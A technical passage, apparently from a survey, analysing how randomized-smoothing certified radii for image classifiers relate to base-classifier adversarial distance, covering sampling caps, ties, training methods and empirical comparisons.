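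CERTIFY computes the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on pA from k and n. This bound is the probability p at which a label would win k or more of the n votes with a chance of exactly α, the accepted failure rate (0.001 by default). If p is above one half, CERTIFY reports the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains. Cohen and colleagues justify this short form of the radius by observing that the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up.

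CERTIFY's guarantee applies to each input separately and limits only overestimates of the radius, so it doesn't cover comparisons between inputs. If CERTIFY reports 0.40 for one input and 0.30 for another, the second may still have the larger R.

The confidence bound lowers the reported radii. When every input gets the same n and α, the bound rises with the vote count k, so ranking inputs by reported radius is the same as ranking them by votes.

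### Ties at both ends

The largest radius that CERTIFY can report is the one for an input whose noisy copies all agree. A label with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives p = α^(1/n), so the largest reportable radius is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

This cap rises very slowly with n. For α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies n | Largest radius | At σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
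| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Accepting a higher failure rate raises the cap only slightly. At n = 100,000, increasing α from 0.001 to 0.01 raises it from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

All inputs without an observed error receive the same radius, so the most robust inputs are tied. Results in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, suggest that such ties are common. For an ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5, they certified no images at radius 2.0 with up to 100,000 copies per image, because the cap was 1.91. With up to 500,000 copies, the cap rose to 2.10 and they certified 29.8% of images at 2.0. Certifying an image at 2.0 requires a lower bound of about 0.99997 on pA, so nearly all of these images must have been at or close to the cap with 100,000 copies. These images are more than half of the 54.8%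 that received any radius for the correct label.

Abstentions also create ties at the bottom of the ranking. With 100,000 noisy copies, a label needs about 50.5% of the votes to receive a radius, and with 1,000 it needs about 55%. Chen and colleagues give every abstention a radius of zero, whether the label won 50% of the votes or 20%. If 30% of inputs have the maximum radius and the classifier abstains on another 20%, 13% of all pairs are tied, which limits Kendall's tau to 0.87.

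The fixed-label formula can break ties among abstentions but not ties at the cap, where every count is n. Ties at the cap matter little to someone looking for the least robust inputs, but ties among abstentions affect the inputs they are looking for.

The cap also distorts averages. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that comparisons by average certified radius depend strongly on the number of copies. They suggest reporting the distribution of pA instead.

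### Lower noise restores the order but hides it

As σ decreases, the exact certified radii eventually fall into the same order as the base radii, but errors also become too rare to observe with a fixed number of noisy copies. The slab input, 0.5 from each wall, and the input 0.45 from a single wall show both effects. The table gives the average number of errors in 100,000 copies and the radii that CERTIFY typically reports.

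| σ | Errors, two walls | Errors, one wall | Reported radius, two walls | Reported radius, one wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4,550 | 3,593 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.15 | 86 | 135 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

At σ = 0.25, the sample is large enough to show the order of the certified radii clearly, but that order is the reverse of the base radii's. At σ = 0.10, the exact certified radii are 0.49 and 0.45, in the right order, but both are above the cap of 0.38. CERTIFY then gives a tie about 69% of the time, the right order 27% and the wrong order 4%.

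Between these levels, from about σ = 0.125 to 0.18, the order is right and the expected difference in errors is at least two standard errors. We can find this range only because we know the shape of both boundaries. Other pairs of inputs have different ranges, and some may have none.

More copies would extend the range downward, but the cost grows very quickly. For a flat boundary at distance d, the average number of copies per error is

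1/Φ(−d/σ) ≈ √(2π) · (d/σ) · exp(d²/2σ²)

This is 741 copies when d is 3σ, about 32,000 at 4σ, 3.5 million at 5σ and one billion at 6σ. Halving the noise can raise the requirement from 741 copies to a billion. We would need roughly two million copies of each example input to separate the two by two standard errors at σ = 0.10. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took 15 seconds per 100,000 copies, so this would take about five minutes per image. At σ = 0.05, the slab input would produce about one error in 10²³ copies.

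### When two inputs can be told apart

Even without ties, two inputs can change places by chance. The observed vote share has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true pA. Dividing by the slope of Φ converts this into a standard error for the radius:

σ√(p(1−p)/n) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At p = 0.99, the standard error is about 0.12σ for n = 1,000 and 0.012σ for n = 100,000. It also grows with p, and for n = 100,000 it is 0.005σ at p = 0.9, 0.03σ at p = 0.999 and 0.08σ at p = 0.9999. The radii of the most robust inputs are therefore estimated least precisely, even when they are below the cap.

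One way to compare two inputs is to estimate each radius from its vote share, without the confidence bound, and divide the difference by the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. A ratio above about 1.96 means the radii differ significantly at the usual 5% level. If σ = 0.25 and the exact radii are 0.58 and 0.55, 1,000 copies of each input typically give a ratio of about 0.8, and the estimates come out in the wrong order about one time in five. With 100,000 copies, the ratio is about 8. It reaches 1.96 on average at around 6,000 copies.

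The normal approximation fails near the cap, where errors are few, but the error counts can be tested directly. If two inputs have the same pA and the same n, each observed error is equally likely to come from either input. When one input has no errors, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, since six fair coin tosses all land on the same side only about 3% of the time. With 100,000 copies, an input with five errors has a reported radius of 3.59σ, so any reported radius from 3.59σ to the cap of 3.81σ is statistically indistinguishable from the cap.

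These thresholds apply to one pair chosen in advance. A thousand inputs make 499,500 pairs, so testing each at the 5% level would declare many false differences. For a rank correlation over a whole test set, it is more useful to certify the same inputs twice with fresh noise and compute Kendall's tau between the two runs. A low value would mean that sampling error alone prevents close agreement with the base radii.

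### Different numbers of copies for different inputs

Ranking inputs by reported radius gives the same order as ranking them by votes only if every input gets the same number of copies. An input with no errors in 30,000 copies gets a radius of 3.50σ, while one with five errors in 100,000 gets 3.59σ. The first input ranks lower by radius only because the program stopped sampling it earlier.

Chen and colleagues' method also varies the number of copies per input, but it limits the resulting loss of radius. It estimates pA roughly from a small first sample, then chooses the smallest number of copies that should keep the radius within a set distance of its full-sample value. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, a limit of 0.05 cut the average number of copies from 100,000 to about 26,000 and the running time from 962 minutes to 250. If no radius falls by more than 0.05, any two inputs whose full-sample radii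 differ by more than 0.05 keep their order.

Giving every image 26,000 copies takes the same compute, but it lowered some radii by up to 0.35, which is also how far the cap falls (from 3.81 to 3.46). A uniform cut treats images with equal vote shares equally, but it leaves more of the robust images tied at the cap. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this by giving more copies to inputs with high pA.

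### Predicting pA with a network

Two methods from 2026 replace most of the sampling at test time with a prediction that takes little compute. RRISE, from Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict pA from the clean image. They run the base classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share of votes for each label. The second network starts as a copy of the base classifier, and in the main experiments they train only its final part to predict those shares. A new image then needs one run instead of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the preparation takes as much compute as certifying about 50,000 images by sampling.

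The prediction q can be too high, so Park and colleagues subtract a safety margin δ. On a separate set of images, they compare q with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound from sampling and choose δ so that q − δ does not exceed the bound for a fixed share of the images. The reported radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

The guarantee holds on average over images. For a random new image from the same distribution, q − δ is at most pA with at least a chosen probability. The method could fail on every image of a rare type and still meet this guarantee. The main experiments permit a failure rate of 25%, compared with 0.1% for each input in Cohen and colleagues' usual settings. When the method fails, the reported radius may exceed R, though g's true radius may still be larger than the reported one.

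Since δ is the same for every image, it does not affect the ranking, which depends only on q. It does limit the size of the radii, because q cannot exceed 1. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the margins in Park and colleagues' results imply these limits:

| Permitted failure rate | Margin δ | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

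This limit compresses the differences between robust images, though it does not create exact ties as the sampling cap does. At σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to exact radii of 0.77 and 0.93. With a perfect prediction and δ = 0.02, RRISE would give 0.508 and 0.513. The network probably cannot distinguish two such images, because Park and colleagues select its final version by average absolute error in pA, which hardly changes if the network confuses them.

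The measured agreement with sampling is weaker evidence than it appears, because RRISE's figures seem to measure the accuracy of the labels, not how many images received a certificate. Park and colleagues report that RRISE's share of images certified with the correct label was within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's on all four datasets, including 70.3% against 70.9% on CIFAR-10. However, RRISE's figures are identical at every permitted failure rate. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the margin at a 1% failure rate is 0.76, so no image can receive a radius, yet the reported share is still 33.9%.

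Park and colleagues also compare average radii among images whose lower bound on pA is between 0.50 and 0.75. RRISE and sampling give the same averages to two decimals, 0.08 on two datasets and 0.03 on the other two. But bounds spread evenly over that range would give an average radius of 0.08 at σ = 0.25 and 0.03 at σ = 0.10, even if the network had assigned them to the wrong images. A rank correlation between q and sampled vote shares across images would test the ranking directly.

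### Approving inputs at a fixed radius

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer at one radius r chosen in advance. The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the model, and approves the input if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues set this threshold by running the ordinary smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and limiting how often the proxy approves images that smoothing does not certify.

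This guarantee also holds only on average over future inputs, not for a particular input or class. By default, the expected share of inputs where an attacker changes the label and the proxy still approves is at most 5%, for any perturbation up to length r.

The test of the proxy used ImageNet and a 50-layer network at σ = 0.5, with 2,000 noisy copies for the smoothing certificate. The last column follows from the other three.

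| Radius r | Certified by sampling | Approved by proxy | Approved by proxy only | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 86% |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 74% |

In most of the disagreements, the proxy rejects an image that sampling certifies, and these rejections become more common as r grows. To allow for an attacker, the method tightens the calibration rate from 5% to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), which is 0.4% at r = 0.50 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calibration rule counts one extra failure as a precaution, so with 500 images the lowest rate it can establish is about 0.2%, and the basic proxy cannot approve anything at r = 0.75. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image approved 38.9% of images at that radius with a vision transformer, a different type of network, compared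 with 59.8% for sampling.

A yes-or-no answer can only divide inputs into two groups. At r = 0.14, the groups contain 56% and 44% of the images, so about half of all pairs are tied and Kendall's tau cannot exceed about 0.49. Several radii would give more groups. The confidence score behind the decision could rank inputs more finely, but it comes from a single noisy copy, so the same image can score differently each time. The guarantee also does not cover the order of the scores.

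## How training changes the relationship

Training can change the base radius d and the certified radius R by very different amounts. Suppose inputs lie on a line, σ = 0.25, and the base classifier f mislabels two regions to the right of the input 0, a narrow interval from 0.10 to 0.11 and everything beyond 0.30. One kind of training might move the boundary at 0.30 out to 0.60 but leave the narrow interval mislabeled. Another might correct only the narrow interval.

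| Base classifier | Base radius d | pA | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.870 | 0.28 |
| Wall moved to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.977 | 0.50 |
| Sliver removed | 0.30 | 0.885 | 0.30 |

Moving the wall farther from the input nearly doubles the certified radius R but doesn't change d, the distance to the base classifier's nearest error, whereas removing the sliver triples d and hardly changes R. Choosing between the two retrained classifiers by certified radius would therefore favor the one whose nearest error is a third as far away.

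Training on noisy inputs tends to produce the first change, because its loss averages over noisy copies of each input, and an error region adds to that loss only as often as noise lands in it. Adversarial training tends to produce the second, because it searches a small ball around each input for the worst point. Ford and colleagues also found that the two kinds of training change different quantities.

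### Base classifiers trained without noise

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared certificates for networks of the same design trained with and without noise. Each figure is a certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 |
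|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 4% | 7% |
| Trained without noise, denoiser in front | 33% | 56% |
| Trained on noisy inputs | 52% | 59% |

Without noise training or a denoiser, g mislabels most images even before any attack. Its accuracy was 12% on ImageNet and 10% on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would do as well. The base classifiers are far more accurate on clean images, so f and g must disagree on most inputs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, repeated the comparison on both datasets at several noise levels and again found that certified accuracy drops sharply when f is trained only on clean data.

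The base radii of such networks are small too. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) notes that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under attacks of length 0.5. R and d are therefore both small, but this agreement is little evidence about ranking, because the causes differ. Noise of length 14 disrupts the network, which makes R small, while a single error very close to x is enough to make d small.

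Lin and colleagues propose a way to certify these networks without retraining them. Their method approximates the network by a linear function around x, calculates how noise would spread that function's scores, and samples labels from a distribution fitted to the result. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and offer a theoretical justification for the certificate. However, the linear approximation relies on the noise being small, and the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the fitted distribution. If full-length noise often changes the real network's label, the computed radius can exceed what the network's votes would support.

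Such a radius may be closer to d than to R. Take two classes with fixed network weights, and let m be the gap between their scores at x and ∇m its gradient. Under the linear approximation the noisy gap is normal with mean m and standard deviation σ‖∇m‖₂, so

σΦ⁻¹(pA) = m / ‖∇m‖₂

This is the usual first-order estimate of the distance from x to f's boundary, and σ cancels as it does for a linear classifier. Lin and colleagues also include uncertainty about the last layer's weights, which changes the estimate. Still, ranking points by their radii could give a considerably different order from ranking them by sampled votes.

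### Base classifiers trained on noise

Noise training adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image and keeps its label. In *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jeong and Shin (2020) add a second term to the loss, which penalises f when its confidence scores vary between noisy copies of the same image. If the scores never vary, f gives every noisy copy the same label, so this term targets pA directly. They observe that the average distance to the nearest error is close to zero for standard networks, and that f need not be perfectly smooth for g to be robust. Neither loss specifically penalises errors in a region so small that noise lands there once in a million draws.

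Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained, smoothed networks did much better than an attacked network of the same architecture, but the attacked network had been trained on clean images. The comparison therefore combines the effects of noise training and voting, so it does not show how far noise training moved f's nearest errors.

Noise training can make g less accurate. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, analyse two-class problems in which the learner finds the best possible classifier for its training data, and vary the training noise and smoothing noise separately. Whether noise training helps depends on what they call the interference distance, roughly the average gap between separate regions of one class.

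If the regions are far apart, training noise shrinks each one and smoothing shrinks it again. Pal and Sulam prove that, for a family of problems with widely separated round regions, any training noise in the range they consider increases g's error on clean inputs.

If the regions are close together, training noise can fill the gaps between them. The following example has the same structure as a one-dimensional example from Pal and Sulam. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 5. The true label is 1 from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5, and 0 elsewhere. The smoothing noise is uniform over an interval of width 9. Without noise training, label 1 never gets more than four ninths of the votes, so g returns 0 everywhere and is wrong on 80% of inputs. Training noise of width 2.5 makes label 1 more likely than label 0 throughout the gap, so f learns to return 1 from 0 to 5. Label 1 then gets most of the votes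 across that range, and g is wrong only in the gap, on 20% of inputs. If the gap were wider than 1.25, half the width of the training noise, f would keep it and the benefit would disappear.

In this example, noise training raises both the vote share and d. For the input 1.9, the distance to the nearest change in f's label rises from 0.1 to 1.9. But the boundary that training removed was correct, so a larger base radius can mean that f now misclassifies a small class region nearby.

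In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pal and Sulam found that some training noise always reduced g's error, and that the best training noise level can differ from the smoothing level. They conclude that real image classes probably lie close together by their definition. Their results concern accuracy on clean inputs, which limits g's robustness but does not measure it. The idealised learner also lacks the thin error regions that ordinary training leaves in a real network and that make d differ from R in the first example.

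### Adversarially trained base classifiers

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a nearby one that an attack has chosen to raise the loss. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares three versions on CIFAR-10. The ordinary version attacks the base classifier f and trains it on the adversarial inputs. The second adds noise to those inputs before training on them. The third, the paper's proposed method SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier instead and trains f on noisy copies of the adversarial input.

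SmoothAdv gave the best certificates overall. Salman and colleagues report that ordinary adversarial training provides good accuracy under attack but noticeably lower certified accuracy. This may be because it removes errors in a small ball around x but leaves f unreliable on the noisy copies that determine pA, which lie farther from x. The longest perturbations in their training had length 2.0, whereas a typical noise vector on CIFAR-10 has length 6.7 even at σ = 0.12, their lowest noise level.

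This is good evidence that one training method can improve d much more than R. It does not show that the models rank in opposite orders by the two radii, because the comparison plots only certified accuracy, without results from attacks on each model's unsmoothed f.

Compared with plain noise training, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. Both used the same certificate, so the gain came from a different base classifier f. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv's certified accuracy exceeded the accuracy of the noise-trained smoothed classifiers under attack. The smoothed classifier g must therefore have become more robust, because a tighter lower bound alone could not produce this result.

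SmoothAdv's attack on g illustrates how little this reveals about f. The attack averages f's confidence in the correct label over the noise and looks for a perturbation that lowers this average. An attack that instead averages the losses on individual noisy copies looks for an adversarial example of f that survives noise. Cohen and colleagues had tried this second attack against smoothed classifiers and found it ineffective.

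Training also changes how many ties abstentions cause. For the models with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the certification procedure abstained on 15.2% of images after noise training and on 3.3% after SmoothAdv.

### A denoiser in front of a standard classifier

Denoised smoothing puts a noise-removing network, the denoiser, in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier f. Salman and colleagues stress that the certificate then applies to the pair, not to the original classifier. In their experiments, adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 4% to 33%, although the classifier's weights, and therefore its distance to its nearest error, stayed the same. They add that the denoiser has to remove Gaussian noise and is not meant to remove adversarial perturbations.

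Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. They passed its output to a large standard classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Part of the gain over earlier work comes from larger networks and more training data.

This method complicates any comparison with d in two ways. First, Carlini and colleagues set the denoiser's strength based on σ, so d depends on the noise level. Second, d is measured from the clean image, which contains less noise than the denoiser expects, so an attack on f at x tests f on a kind of input that certification almost never uses. The second problem also affects networks trained only on noisy images.

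The denoiser can lower pA for reasons unrelated to nearby errors. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports that denoisers sometimes hallucinate, producing an image that no longer matches the original. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images selected by confidence improved the certificates. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that errors accumulate when denoising takes many steps. Carlini and colleagues use a single step and found that classifiers were more accurate on its output.

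Research on diffusion-based purification gives some evidence about the robustness of the denoiser and classifier pair itself. Purification adds noise to an input once, denoises it and classifies the result, with no vote. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such systems on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the exact random numbers. A version that was random only in the initial noise lost almost all its resistance. A version that also adds noise during denoising lost most of its resistance only when the attacker knew both sets of random numbers. They conclude that randomness mainly keeps attackers from finding the best attack direction, and that the denoiser itself removes adversarial perturbations poorly.

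*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It reports that purified CIFAR-10 images end up farther from the clean originals than the attacked images were before purification.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) provides contrary evidence. It fixed the noise pattern in a purification system and still measured 67% accuracy under attack, compared with 88% for the random version. Its models and attacks differ from those of Liu and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable. But the findings of Liu and colleagues carry more weight, because a successful attack proves that an error is nearby, whereas a failed one may have missed it.

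Fixing the initial noise amounts to testing f at one noisy copy of x, so these experiments do not measure d at x. Liu and colleagues also limited the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change. Their result is compatible with a large certified radius, because the vote over noisy copies can be stable even if an attacker could easily change f's output at each one. Indeed, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all noisy copies lie within R of an error.

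### Why confident inputs dominate the average

Researchers often compare training methods by average certified radius, the mean of R over a test set, with R set to zero for misclassified images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al.) shows that this average rewards improvements on inputs that are already robust. The paper defines pA as the share of noisy copies that receive the true label, so a value below one half usually means that g is wrong.

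The slope of the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(pA), is about 2.5σ at pA = 0.5, 38σ at 0.99 and 2,500σ at 0.9999. With 100,000 noisy copies per input, raising one input's pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average certified radius as raising another's from 0 to 0.76. Raising a pA from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the radius counts as zero at both values.

In the extreme case, a classifier that always returns the same label has pA = 1 for every image of that class. Sun and colleagues prove that its average radius grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. With two equally common classes, it is wrong half the time, but at σ = 1 and 200 copies per image its average radius is 0.913, compared with 0.909 for a classifier with pA = 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier also has an infinite base radius everywhere, so R and d agree perfectly.

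Training methods have moved in this direction. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that newer methods leave more images with pA near 0 and more near 1 than noise training does, with a similar pattern on ImageNet. One of these methods is CAT-RS, which Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) introduced in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*. It uses each training image's accuracy under noise as a proxy for its adversarial robustness, and withholds the adversarial part of the loss from images that are unlikely to benefit. The ranking of images by pA therefore helps determine which ones the model learns to handle robustly.

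Sun and colleagues measured the emphasis on easy images by comparing the average size of the training gradient for images with pA above and below one half. The ratio was 0.45 for noise training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

They then designed a training recipe to exploit the metric. It begins with ordinary noise training. After 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data, it permanently discards every training image whose pA is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. It samples the remaining images more often if their certified radii are larger. Finally, it uses an attack to turn each noise vector, without changing its length, toward a direction in which f makes an error, so the model can still learn from easy images when random noise no longer causes mistakes.

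The recipe kept 91% of the CIFAR-10 training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0. It achieved the highest average radius of all the methods tested at each level. The results at σ = 0.5 include the consistency method of Jeong and Shin:

| Training method | Average radius | Certified at 0 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
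| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 16.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Discard recipe | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Ranking these methods by average radius gives the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy at radius 0. The average radius is 35% higher with the discard recipe than with noise training, but the share of images with no radius for the correct label is also higher, at 40.7% compared with 31.3%. If all those images are assigned a radius of zero, the resulting ties limit Kendall's tau to at most 0.90 for noise training and 0.83 for the discard recipe. More images also have radii near the sampling cap of 1.91 with the discard recipe.

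At σ = 0.5, the attack on the noise vectors contributes more to the lost accuracy than discarding hard images does. Discarding alone gave an average radius of 0.627 and an accuracy of 68.4% at radius 0, almost the same as noise training. The attack alone reduced accuracy at radius 0 to 63.4%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone lowered it from 51.5% to 46.8%.

An average can therefore improve while the least robust inputs stay the same or get worse. These experiments concern g's certificates, so "hard" here means a low pA, not a small base radius.

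### Ranking inputs and ranking models

Whether R orders inputs by base radius within one classifier is a separate question from whether average R orders classifiers by average base radius. Pooling inputs from several models can confuse the two, as in this example with two inputs per model:

| Model and input | Base radius d | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, input A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Model 1, input B | 0.20 | 0.20 |
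| Model 2, input A | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Model 2, input B | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Within each model the order is reversed, so tau is −1. All four pairs across models are in the right order, which makes the pooled tau 0.33. The pooled tau is positive only because the second model is better on both measures. A study of the ranking within models should therefore compute tau for each model separately.

Sun and colleagues prefer to compare models by the distribution of pA rather than its average. By this test, one model is better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its images has a pA above the threshold. The discard recipe is better than CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, and CAT-RS is better than both SmoothAdv and the consistency method. None of these is better than noise training, which has the largest share of images above thresholds from 0.5 to about 0.65. A model that is better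 at every threshold may still be worse on particular images, because the distribution does not record which image has which pA.

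## Measurements of noise robustness and adversarial distance on the same inputs

Testing whether certified radii rank real images in the same order as base radii requires measuring both on the same images. Ford and colleagues came close to this when they tested whether a network's errors on noisy images explain its adversarial examples.

### The noise level that causes 1% errors

For each test image, Ford and colleagues estimated the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies, and the distance from the clean image to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. They tested three wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, one each with ordinary, noise and adversarial training, and two Inception networks for ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with noise training.

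For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error is 2.33 times the noise level at which the error rate is 1%. Most of the plotted points lay close to this prediction, so Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as one would expect from the errors in noise.

At an error rate of 1%, 2.33σ is also the certified radius R in its short form. The experiment therefore compares R with d, but with a different σ for each image. This makes agreement easier to reach than at a fixed σ, as three inputs on a line show:

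| Where the errors lie | Base radius d | σ for 1% errors | R at that σ | R at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond 0.5 on both sides | 0.50 | 0.194 | 0.452 | 0.42 |
| Beyond 0.45 on one side | 0.45 | 0.193 | 0.450 | 0.45 |
| Only between 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.121 | 0.55 |

At σ = 0.25, R ranks the three inputs in exactly the wrong order. The 1% noise levels rank them correctly, though the first two nearly tie. An input with a close error usually reaches a 1% error rate at a low σ, where the closest errors matter most. Very thin error regions can still be missed, because if the errors lay only between 0.100 and 0.101, no noise level would produce an error rate above 0.24%. The results of Ford and colleagues therefore support a match between R and d when σ suits the image, but they are weaker evidence for a match in ordinary certification, which uses one σ for all images.

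### What the plotted medians hide

Each point in the plot is the median of 50 images, which removes most of the scatter between individual images. If the scatter is normally distributed, the median of 50 values varies less than a fifth as much as a single value. If the two quantities are jointly normal with a Kendall's tau of only 0.33 across single images, and each group of 50 contains images with similar 1% noise levels, tau across the group medians would be about 0.81. The points can therefore lie close to a line even if one quantity predicts the ranking of individual images on the other poorly.

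The search for errors also stopped at a distance of 1. That distance corresponds to a 1% noise level of 0.43 under the linear formula, so the plot cannot confirm the prediction for images that tolerate more noise. Images that the network misclassifies without noise fit the prediction automatically, because Ford and colleagues define errors by the true label, which makes both quantities zero for these images.

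The paper's single-image cases are more mixed:

| Image | σ | Linear prediction | Nearest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, case from the appendix | 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, errors labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The prediction in the middle row follows from the reported error rate of about 1.7%. The printed numbers for the "frog" case are inconsistent. The stated error rate of 0.21% gives a prediction of 0.115, while 2.1% would give the printed 0.081, so the paper may have a misplaced decimal point. Either way, the nearest error found is farther away than predicted, by 38% if the prediction is 0.115 and by 96% if it is 0.081.

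For the panda, an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error, "indri", at distance 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. But the prediction uses only the 0.1% of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle". If the indri region had a flat boundary 0.024 away, about 38% of noisy copies would land in it, and the linear formula would give the correct distance once it included them. If almost no noisy copies land there, the region is thin or strongly curved, and R is far larger than d. Distinguishing these cases requires counting all wrong labels in the noise as well as allowing all wrong labels in the attack.

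Ford and colleagues also made a comparison image by image, attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each image and recording the median distance to an error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the true median cannot exceed R, and the measured medians were close to R for all five networks. This is good evidence that R measures how near the noisy copies are to errors. It is weaker evidence about d, because the clean image can be much farther from an error than its noisy copies are, or much closer.

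### How training moved the two measurements

Noise training and adversarial training both raised the average 1% noise level and the average distance to the nearest error found, but noise training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the linear prediction. Its errors were farther away than predicted from its noise results, so R would tend to underestimate d for that network.

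The two kinds of robustness can move in opposite directions. On MNIST, Ford and colleagues tested a network that adversarial training had made robust to small changes in every pixel. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it labelled 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When the noise instead switched off a fifth of the pixels at random, it labelled 27.5% correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Earlier research had found that the adversarially trained network works partly by thresholding its input, which removes small changes but not large ones. The training limited the largest change to any pixel, not the Euclidean length of the change, so this result does not directly show a gap between R and d.

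### Comparisons between groups of images

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, used attacks and smoothing to test whether networks are less robust for some groups of people or classes of objects. For each group, they plotted the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose estimated distance to the boundary exceeds a threshold, as that threshold varies. The area under this curve equals the group's average estimated distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. They scored each group by how far its area was above or below that of the other images.

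They say that an attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary and smoothing gives a lower bound. The upper bound does apply to d, but the lower bound applies to the smoothed classifier's radius, so d need not lie between the two estimates.

To check their methods, Nanda and colleagues used multinomial logistic regression, a linear classifier for which they could compute exact distances to the decision boundary. Across 151 groups from five datasets, they counted how often each method agreed with the exact calculation on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks each agreed for 125 groups (83%) and smoothing for 101 (67%), compared with about half expected from random guessing.

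These numbers are surprisingly low for linear classifiers. R equals d exactly when there are two classes but not when there are more, though smoothing should still do fairly well then. DeepFool approximates each boundary as flat, so it should find a linear classifier's nearest boundary almost exactly, yet it disagreed with the exact calculation for 26 groups. Some of these disagreements probably come from groups that are about as robust as the rest, where a small error reverses the sign of the score.

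The next comparison used deep networks, for which no exact distances were available. The table gives the share of groups for which smoothing and an attack agreed on the sign:

| Dataset | Smoothing and DeepFool | Smoothing and Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Adience (faces) | 83% | 80% |
| UTKFace (faces) | 74% | 73% |
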